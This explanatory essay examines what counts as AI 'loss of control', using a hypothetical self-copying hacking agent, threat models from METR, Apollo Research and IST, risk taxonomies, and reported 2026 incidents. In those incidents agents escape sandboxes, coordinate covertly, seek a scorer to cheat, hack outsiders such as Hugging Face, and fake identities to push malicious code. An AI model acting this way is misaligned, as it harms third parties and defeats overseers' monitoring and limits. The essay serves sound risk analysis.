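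*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims more generally that once an AI system can copy itself reliably, shutting down servers and monitoring its requests to a provider no longer work, and the copies that are best at avoiding detection crowd out the rest. This crowding out can only happen if some copies avoid detection better than others. Ten copies of one model start out nearly identical, so the effect would be small at first.

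Leaving deliberate releases out of the definition would also exclude what is probably the easier route to an agent nobody can recall. Air and colleagues note that a model escaping on its own initiative would have to obtain its weights and find suitable hardware, whereas a criminal with an open-weight model already has both. They add that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025.

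Who launched the agent still matters to the response in one respect, because the operator has information that the responders need. A tester would probably ring the six firms and hand over the logs, while the extortion group would hide them. Police who arrested the group might find a list of infected machines.

### METR's model of rogue replication

Much of this thinking goes back to a threat model, or account of how a particular harm could come about, that the independent evaluator METR proposed in July 2023 and called autonomous replication and adaptation. As *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes it, an agent earns money, perhaps through freelance work or cybercrime, and spends it on computing power. It also makes copies of itself and adapts to obstacles. METR stated that the agent did not have to steal its own weights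 or escape from its developer. An agent that somebody launched on purpose could therefore qualify.

METR set out its *rogue replication* threat model in November 2024. In a later summary, METR describes three things an agent must be able to do:

1. acquire the resources it needs to operate independently of humans;
2. maintain those resources;
3. prevent anyone from shutting them down.

Stix and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether an agent must also be able to copy itself before this kind of danger arises.

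The ten stray copies only partly fit the model. They acquired machines by breaking into them, and they have avoided shutdown so far, but only because the stop command never reached them. Nothing in the example suggests they could survive for long if people looked for them.

METR thinks an escaped agent would find it very difficult to keep operating, because it would have to run complex operations reliably while avoiding the police and fraud investigators. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. In November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged rogue replication very unlikely within the next six months. The model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about two hours and 42 minutes. METR's deliberately aggressive projection of this task length for April 2026 was about 13 hours.

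That forecast has now expired, and by May 2026 Air and colleagues had shown agents breaking into deliberately weak servers and installing working copies of a model there. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat self-replication by itself as a reason for stronger safeguards. METR has changed its priorities too. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* concentrates on agents inside the companies that develop them, so it does not cover an extortion group with a downloaded model. It proposes to examine whether the companies' agents are misaligned, whether they could get away with serious harm and how much they speed up AI research.

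### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues wanted policymakers to be able to tell a minor failure from a disaster. They use two criteria. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set off. These criteria give three degrees:

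- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can eventually do so, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

Deviation is part of the scheme but does not count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that deleted a database after its users had told it not to change anything.

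Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what writers on AI risk count as loss of control, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity and persistence, using the same cost estimate for both because few scenarios described persistence in any detail. A 2011 US government assessment had counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation and set the border between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion.

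Eight of the scenarios were bounded and four were strict. All four strict scenarios ended in human extinction, which Stix and colleagues priced at about $543.5 trillion. In the bounded scenario closest to the running example, an AI system hacks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself, and the copies steal billions of dollars. The list of scenarios gives the cost as $3 billion, but a footnote gives $30 billion as the lowest cost on the graph, so one of these figures is presumably a mistake.

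All 12 scenarios cost more than $1.4 billion, and Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not cover smaller events. This is rather weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about AI disasters tend to choose large ones. The study is better evidence of what these writers worry about than of what the term covers.

The shared cost estimate is a bigger problem for the running example. An agent that did little damage but was almost impossible to remove would score low on persistence because the damage cost little. Stix and colleagues recognise that the two criteria can diverge, and they list such cases for future research.

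### The warning levels of the Institute for Security and Technology

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, looks for signs that control is slipping. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to get early warning of an attack. Analysts first agree on what to watch for, then record when they actually see it. IST's list has seven indicators:

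- **scheming**, or secretly pursuing other aims while appearing aligned;
- **manipulation** of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems;
- **deception**, or creating false beliefs in people;
- **self-preservation**, or avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- **unauthorised resource acquisition**, such as entering restricted networks;
- **goal misgeneralisation**, or competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but wasn't the intended one;
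- **drift**, a gradual weakening of alignment during use.

The warning levels depend on where these behaviours appear, how often they occur together and how much harm they do.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies with the same finding |
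| 3 | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Failed control and containment, ineffective corrections and harm at scale, or an AI system pursuing misaligned aims with effects that cascade through other systems |

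The schema also includes a threshold beyond which people cannot return a system to a safe state without "destructive measures". The schema's lower levels describe the AI field as a whole more than any single incident, so applying them to one case takes some interpretation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level the world had reached in February 2026.

### The running example on both scales

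The two scales give the running example fairly low ratings throughout.

| Moment | Apollo Research | IST |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | None, since the agent is doing what the group wants | Level 0 |
| Day three | Deviation, unless losses are enormous | Level 2 if the agent disobeyed a clear order, otherwise level 0 |
| After the failed stop command | Still deviation by cost, though harder to contain | Unchanged, unless the copies resisted the command |

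The seven victims would have to lose an average of $200 million each to reach the $1.4 billion border on Apollo Research's scale. This is possible, since Maersk lost up to $300 million to NotPetya, but it would be extraordinary for an attack on 40 machines. Because the stop command failed, the ten copies could keep spreading and raise the cost later. NotPetya's worldwide damage was well past the border.

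IST's rating depends on why the agent left the target company. If it entered a supplier's server against a clear order, that is unauthorised resource acquisition, which belongs at level 2 when it is an isolated incident in real use. If it also hid the break-in from the group, that would be a second indicator and make a case for level 3. Measurable harm is one condition for level 4, but it can hardly be enough alone, because a single deleted company database would then count as a severe warning.

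The copies would have shown self-preservation only if they had done something to avoid the stop command, but in the example the command didn't reach them. If the group's instructions were vague or its settings were wrong, the agent has shown none of the seven behaviours, so the case stays at level 0 even though the group can't reach the ten running copies.

This result is odd, because IST defines loss of control by what "the human operator" can still prevent, constrain or reverse. It arises because most of IST's levels measure suspicious behaviour by models, which is useful for early warning but a poor guide to whether anyone can stop a particular agent. The threshold for destructive measures is more relevant to that question. Wiping ten computers is literally destructive, but companies do it after ordinary infections, so the ten copies probably fall below the threshold IST had in mind.

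### The obedient weapon

Critics of this view think that "loss of control" should mean a model escaping the people who are supposed to oversee it, and that a weapon that does what criminals want is under control, however much damage it does. Stix and colleagues provide some support for this, since they think loss of control is implausible without a malfunction, which may be misalignment or some other failure of the system. They accept that misuse could cause a malfunction but leave such routes out of their analysis.

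There are practical reasons for the narrower meaning. Developers can address models that evade oversight by improving alignment and containment, while obedient agents used by criminals are largely a matter for the police. A broad meaning would also cover much old software. Robert Morris could not stop his worm in 1988, and few people would want to use the same term for that and for a superhuman AI system that nobody can shut down. Stix and colleagues worry that using the term for minor events amounts to "crying wolf" and will make people sceptical of serious ones.

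Supporters reply that the extortion group tried to stop its agent and failed. They argue that the group does not control the ten copies, even if the copies are carrying out their original orders perfectly. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army officer, went on fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought the messages announcing the end of the war were fakes. He stayed loyal, but his government could not direct him for almost 30 years. He gave up only when his former commander flew out to relieve him in person.

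Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also quote a broader account of loss of control from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper lists several routes to loss of control, including one in which "an individual deliberately unleashes a powerful system". So not all researchers who worry about superintelligence insist that a model must escape by itself for the case to count as loss of control.

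The running example may meet even the requirement of a malfunction. Stix and colleagues count software failures as malfunctions, and they define an AI system as more than its model. A command channel that fails to reach ten of 40 copies is therefore arguably a malfunction of the system. The requirement would exclude a different case, in which the agent and its stop command worked exactly as the group intended.

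The comparison with Morris is harder to answer, because his worm does fit the definition of loss of control used here. Supporters can accept this and say that the worm was out of control until administrators removed it. The term then becomes less alarming, and anyone who uses it has to say how large the loss is and how long it may last. That drawback seems acceptable, because the label covers any agent that cannot be recalled, whether it follows its instructions or defies them.

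### Whose control counts

The reply about the failed stop command assumes that the operator's control is what matters. IST's definition makes the same assumption, so the running example clearly counts as a loss of control, because the group had control at launch and later lost it over ten copies. If the stop command worked perfectly but the group chose not to send it, all 40 copies would keep running and the victims would be worse off, but there would be no loss of control under this definition. This is sensible if the aim is to keep loss of control separate from misuse, though it means that a competent group could do any amount of damage without it counting as a loss of control.

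Whether the developer still has control is a poor test of loss of control for an open-weight model, because the developer gave up control by publishing the weights. By that test, every copy would be out of control, including those used for harmless tasks such as translating letters. The test makes more sense for a hosted model.

Society's control can mean control by anyone at all, or the ability of lawful authorities, hosting firms and the owners of infected machines to end the attack together. The strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use requires a system to be outside *anyone's* control, so a gang with a working stop command would be enough to rule out loss of control. The second meaning is more likely to matter to the police if they cannot find the gang. In the running example, the authorities, firms and owners can probably end the attack, so the group has lost control of the ten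 copies but society probably has not.

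## How risk taxonomies sort the case, and the argument for more than one label

Each of the three labels fits only part of the running example. People who catalogue AI risks have the same problem, because one event can involve a malicious person, a technical fault and a badly behaved model. By March 2026, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) included 74 published taxonomies and similar frameworks, which together list 1,725 risks. Some taxonomies allow an event to fall into several categories, while others require the coder to pick one.

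### Four taxonomies and three operators

Google DeepMind's researchers sort severe risks mainly by who has bad intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas:

- **misuse**, in which the user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", against the developer's intent;
- **misalignment**, in which the AI system "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend;
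- **mistakes**, in which the system causes such harm but "did not know" that it would;
- **structural risks**, which arise between several people, organisations or AI systems, and which no change to a single person or system would have prevented.

The definition of misuse does not require the user to have chosen the victim. The extortion group told its agent to break into computers, which is harmful whoever owns them, so the break-ins on all 40 machines arguably count as misuse. This is a good argument for applying that label to the whole event. If the agent entered the six other firms against a clear order, misalignment applies as well. Read literally, the definition of misalignment even covers the 15 machines at the target company, since the agent presumably knew that it was harming somebody and the developer did not want it to. Shah and colleagues probably don't mean this, because they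 treat the AI system as the adversary in misalignment and the user as the adversary in misuse.

The authorised tester did not ask for any harm. If a wrong setting caused the agent to misidentify the 25 outside machines as the client's, its break-ins were mistakes. But they fit that category poorly because Shah and colleagues limit mistakes to "a short sequence of outputs", and this agent worked for three days. The state agency's attack is misuse only if the developer objects to it. If the agency's own government had built the model for such attacks, the definition of misuse would not apply, although the attack would be the same for the victims.

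*International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. Bengio and colleagues put cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, which they define as cases where AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". That definition fits the spread to the six firms quite well. But they accept that somebody might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, for example out of malice or a belief that AI systems deserve more freedom. A deliberate release could therefore count as a malfunction because of its result or as malicious use because of its cause.

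The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, sorts catastrophic AI risks into four types by cause. Malicious use is intentional, AI races come from the competitive environment, organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs have a cause inside the system. Infecting forty machines falls far short of a catastrophe, but these causes still distinguish the possible explanations for the spread. A wrong setting is an organisational failure, even in a criminal organisation, while an agent that ignores its orders is a small-scale case of a rogue AI.

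Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each question also has a third answer, "Other", for risks that are unclear or fit more than one answer. They code risks as other writers have described them, so applying the scheme to an incident goes slightly beyond its original use.

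The table below assumes that a wrong setting caused the spread. Its last column shows what changes if the agent instead disobeyed a clear order.

| Taxonomy | Extortion group | Authorised tester | State agency | If the agent disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistake | Misuse, if the developer objects | Add misalignment, which replaces mistake for the tester |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use and malfunction | Malfunction | Malicious use and malfunction | No change |
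| Center for AI Safety | Malicious use and organisational risk | Organisational risk | Malicious use and organisational risk | Rogue AI replaces organisational risk |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human; intent "Other"; after deployment | Human; unintentional; after deployment | Human; intent "Other"; after deployment | Group and agency: cause becomes "Other". Tester: AI; intentional |

The tester's result in the last cell is surprising because the incident would count as intentional although no human wanted it. Slattery and colleagues call an outcome intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the goal can be the AI system's. By this definition, an agent that enters a supplier's server because it expects to find data there has acted intentionally. Anyone who compares figures for "intentional" harm therefore needs to know whether the coders counted the intentions of humans,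 AI systems or both.

### One branch or several

Shah and colleagues call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and Bengio and colleagues make the same point about theirs. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and they recommend combining the defences from both areas in such mixed cases. For a disobedient agent launched by an extortion group, that means making capable models harder for criminals to obtain and training models to respect limits. The overlap is a minor problem for them, because they built the taxonomy to choose defences and a developer can use several at once.

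The causal coding by Slattery and colleagues allows only one answer to each question. The extortion group's mixed intentions are therefore coded "Other", as a vague description would be. On the question of who caused the risk, 21% of the coded risks were coded "Other". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI systems simplifies the many risks that arise from their interaction. They also sort risks by subject, filing each under the most relevant one, though they accept that subjects overlap. The running example could go under cyberattacks or under AI systems that pursue their own goals. It could also go under dangerous capabilities, which include self-proliferation and can cause harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure.

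Another way to choose a single label is to look for the root cause. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts tests of agent safety into ten risk categories. Direct misuse includes breaking into systems at a user's request, while self-replication and resistance to shutdown belong to a category for autonomy and control. Some behaviour, such as an agent escaping from its test environment, could have a malicious or an innocent cause, and Li and colleagues classify it "by root cause rather than surface behavior". Under that rule, the agent's copying of itself is misuse if the extortion group ordered it and a problem of control if the agent started it by itself.

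The rule is sensible when somebody knows the root cause, as the designer of a test usually does. The six firms in the running example don't know it. The 25 outside break-ins also have at least two causes, the launch and whatever let the agent out of the target company. Choosing one as the root cause is partly a decision about whom to blame.

*TASRA* (2023) classifies risks by accountability, based on whose actions lead to a risk, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. The extortion group is a single actor and acted deliberately towards one company. Whether the action was deliberate has no single answer for the other six companies, so a coder would have to split the event before classifying it.

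### The quarrel over misuse and accident

Many introductions to AI risk divide it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that did something unintended. The causes usually go back further. Their example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

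Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings that make harm likely. They compare it to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche instead of what set it off. In the tester's case, the structural cause might be that security firms compete on price and speed, so a firm that checks the scope carefully loses business. Replacing one careless tester would then make little difference. The extortion group's case has structural causes too, such as suppliers with poorly protected connections to the target.

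"Structural" does not work well as a third category beside misuse and accident, because incentives can encourage both crime and carelessness. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that its own structural categories overlap with misuse and accidents. A separate category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes, so both labels apply.

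The AI researcher David Krueger attacked the division more bluntly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), which is about risks to human survival ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Krueger expects such disasters to come from people who take obvious risks for their own benefit. In Krueger's view, calling the result an "accident" lets these people off too lightly, because it suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming. Calling it "misuse" suggests that they wanted the harm and that the technology did exactly what they intended. Krueger later added that the main objection was to treating the two words as the only options.

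In the comments on Krueger's post, several readers disagreed about what "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes cited the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for which the official commission assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also defended the distinction, saying that newcomers often assume any talk of AI killing everyone must be about villains who want that.

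These replies show that someone can be to blame for an accident, but they don't show that every event is either misuse or an accident. Rob Bensinger proposed that a mixed case counts as an accident if the people involved are completely unable to achieve their aims, because their aims then don't matter. His example was someone who tries to become a dictator with an AI system they can't control. This rule doesn't settle the extortion case, because the group achieved part of its aim by getting into 15 of the target's machines. Krueger's remark that "a known side-effect is not an accident" fits better, at least if the group knew that its agent would probably reach other firms.

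Misuse and accident can also occur together when a person deliberately causes one harm and, by the same act, causes another that they didn't intend. The two labels exclude each other only when a coder applies them to the same harm and accepts a narrow view of intent.

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed abandoning the related distinction between misuse and misalignment, though nearly everyone else at the event relied on it. But the distinction is useful in the running example, because arresting the group would not fix a model that ignores clear limits.

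### Coding the event stage by stage

Dividing the event into stages and labeling each one separately better preserves the useful distinctions. The running example has four stages: the group launches the agent, the agent leaves its scope, it copies itself, and the stop command fails to reach ten copies. At each stage, the person classifying the event asks whether the operator wanted what happened, whether something went wrong, whether the model acted against its instructions, and whether anyone can still do anything about it. Each answer can be yes, no or unknown.

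| Stage | Extortion group | Authorised tester |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Misuse | No harm to label |
| Leaving scope | Accident if a setting was wrong; accident and arguably misuse if the instructions were vague; add misalignment if the agent disobeyed | Accident; add misalignment if the agent disobeyed |
| Copying | Misuse inside the target; outside it, the same labels as for leaving scope | No harm to label inside the client; outside it, the same labels as for leaving scope |
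| Failed recall | Loss of control over ten copies | Loss of control over ten copies |

The state agency's labels match the extortion group's, unless the agency never sends a stop command, in which case the last stage doesn't occur.

Copying deserves its own row because the failed stop command would have mattered much less without it. In the example, the group ordered the copying, but if an agent copied itself without being asked, this stage would also be labelled "misalignment", even if the agent never left the target company.

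The second stage is the hardest to code. An agent that works for three days can produce more text than its model can take in at once, so its software may replace older text with a summary. Li and colleagues warn that the summary can leave out a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite real incidents in which agents then ignored users' explicit limits and resisted being shut down. If the summary left out an order to stay inside the target company, the agent would look disobedient to anyone who had read only the original instructions, but the fault would lie mostly in how the software handled the agent's memory. A coder who could not see the logs should write "unknown" under misalignment.

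The method can be tested on the Morris worm. The launch was at least arguably misuse. The second stage doesn't apply because the worm had no scope to leave. The excess copying was an accident, and Morris's failure to stop the worm was a loss of control. Labeling each stage separately describes the event better than any single label would.

### Blame and statistics

Critics can reply that using several labels makes it easier for everyone to avoid responsibility. The extortion group could blame the accident, the developer could blame the misuse, and the makers of the command software could blame both. Bengio and colleagues note that it is already difficult to assign liability for harm caused by agents, particularly when several agents interact and it is hard to tell when and how something failed.

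That difficulty is a reason to record the stages, because different people are responsible for each one. The group is responsible for the launch, whatever happened afterwards. Whoever wrote the list of permitted addresses is responsible for the wrong setting, and the developer may share responsibility if the model ignored a plain order. A single label would leave most of these people out. Several people can also be responsible for the same harm, so finding a fault in the software doesn't reduce the group's guilt. The critics are right about publicity, though, because journalists need a short description and an operator's lawyers will offer them the mildest label in the sequence.

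The objection about statistics is more practical. If coders label one event as a misuse, an accident and a loss of control, a database that adds up the labels will count it as three incidents. The total might then rise only because coders had started to use more labels per event.

Databases can avoid this by counting events and labels separately. Aviation safety bodies already assign several categories to one crash, so an engine failure that leads to a loss of control is counted in both categories but as only one crash. On death certificates, doctors record the chain of conditions that led to a death, and statisticians then use fixed rules to select one underlying cause for the headline figures. A similar rule for AI incidents might select the first stage at which something went wrong. The extortion group's case would then count as misuse and the tester's as an accident, and the full sequence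 would still be available.

AI auditors have a comparable practice. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) discusses a test of whether GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would reveal email addresses. It did so in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the pressure on it increased. The average, 45%, would hide how quickly the model's protection failed, so the taxonomy bases its grade on the worst result and adds a flag for whether the problem is isolated or widespread. Incident databases could likewise publish one headline label and keep a record of the pattern behind it.

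Allowing only one label per case also distorts statistics. An analyst searching for intentional harms in a database coded like the one by Slattery and colleagues would miss the extortion group's attack, because its mixed intent puts it under "Other".

Different coders may still disagree. Slattery and colleagues had one reviewer code each risk, with discussion where needed, and have not tested whether outsiders would reach the same answers. Coding by stages requires more judgements, which creates more chances to disagree, but some of those judgements are easier. For example, two coders with the same logs should agree on whether the stop command reached every copy, even if they disagree about whether the whole event was misuse or an accident.

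## Whether the agent went beyond its instructions: the incidents of 2026

Operators usually keep private the logs that would settle a case like the running example. But in the summer of 2026, three lawful operators published findings from their logs. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) were each testing how well AI models can hack, and in each case agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with the test. None of the three wanted to harm these outsiders, so the misuse label does not fit, and the cases resemble the authorised tester's more than the extortion group's. It remains unclear whether the agents took their instructions too far, misunderstood them or broke them.

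### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack and submit a piece of secret text, called the flag, as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, and fetched any software they needed from an internal store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI gave the three investigators six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts.

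Many agents could not do what the instructions asked. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with such tasks found that they could leave messages for other agents in the software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents apart.

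| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving notes in the store, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. They decide that it need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Agent traffic brings the store down. Staff discover that agents had gained administrator rights, close some gaps and resume testing. |
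| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems and spread, until Hugging Face locks them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents and then to the link with Hugging Face. It stops the tests. |
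| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of them. The agents ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

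Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. A few agents acted as coordinators and handed out assignments.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags because they had read the benchmark's paper and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI was using no such check, so they could have got full marks immediately. Instead they broke into Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97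 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions, though the investigators did not have time to check the sorting closely.

The agents were wrong about how OpenAI would grade them, but not about whose computers they were attacking. The main evidence for this is their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the hack was an intended part of the task, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

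The agents broke the explicit rule about method, escaped the sandbox and entered a third party's systems. But Wijk and colleagues note that some agents may have treated requests and assignments from other agents as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks this habit carried over to the improvised board.

Training had also rewarded some of the rule-breaking. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but its interface didn't allow this. The agent gave itself full rights over the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. An experiment by Anthropic also suggests that training can encourage rule-breaking. In a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's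 production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, because the models ran on its own servers, but it didn't know that it needed to. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later. Many of the leading agents stopped early on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues think that some unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest.

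### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. Anthropic's prompts had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environment, had left an internet connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

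In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. When it could not find the flag, it came across the real company's website and attacked it, gaining access to several hundred rows of customer data. In its chain of thought, it identified the site as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published malicious software on a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, before the registry's security removed it. One leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it later decided that the internet it was using was a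 simulation.

The third incident involved an internal research model whose practice target shut down partway through the test. The model looked for the target elsewhere and broke into another company's systems. It eventually identified the company as real and stopped.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among transcripts that its first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but the command to end the task did not work because of a fault in the test software. During the run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outsider's machine. Nobody was watching the run, although the repeated attempts to give up were a clear sign that something was wrong.

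Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented all of this by checking the connection, or stopped it by monitoring the runs live. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The victims were in no better position to intervene, since the two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In the British case nobody had left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately. The agents had a security challenge to solve, and UK AISI ran the test 122 times. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. (IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) gives a total of 17, with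 15 by Mythos 5.)

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It made up several online identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The institute knows of no harm to anyone.

The agents apparently had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that it had not previously been clear "that such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training". Mythos 5 therefore crossed a limit that its operator had taken for granted. According to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

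The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had gone on from 25 to 28 July. The maintainer who rejected the code was a more effective safeguard than the institute's containment.

Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that imitated behaviour from both the British case and its own incidents, and that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. They were less likely than Mythos 5 to decide that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do serious harm when they decided they were. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Because the situation was fake, the rates are weak evidence of how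 these models would treat real people.

### What people called the incidents

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software around the model). It based this on the false statement in the prompt, the open connection and the models' own claims that they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic said it had inferred too much about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. It now calls the behaviour misaligned and names two faults: biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means pressing on with a task even when this could cause harm.

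The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* mainly blames the test supply chain, because the same partner built all four environments. That explains well how Claude got onto the internet, but not the British case, in which internet access was intentional and Mythos 5 still targeted strangers.

OpenAI also calls its agents' conduct misaligned, but attributes it to an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. The transcripts strongly support "misaligned", but there is less support for "outlier", because agents had been using the store to exchange notes since May and had already taken it over in June. Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, writes that OpenAI "accidentally exploited" Hugging Face. This is a fair description of the company, which did not intend the break-in,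 but it leaves out the agents that noted the attack was out of scope and carried on.

Some critics think the independent investigation was too limited to settle the matter. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, readers complained that it covered only a few days, left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and allowed OpenAI to redact the text. Wijk and colleagues had already written that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Another reader blamed the benchmark, arguing that a model given an impossible task can proceed only by breaking the rules.

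Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes UK AISI as calling its case "a serious security incident", which leaves the cause open. The institute's report went a little further, and Scientific American highlighted its reference to "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", which is presumably based on the invented identities. In the United States, a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

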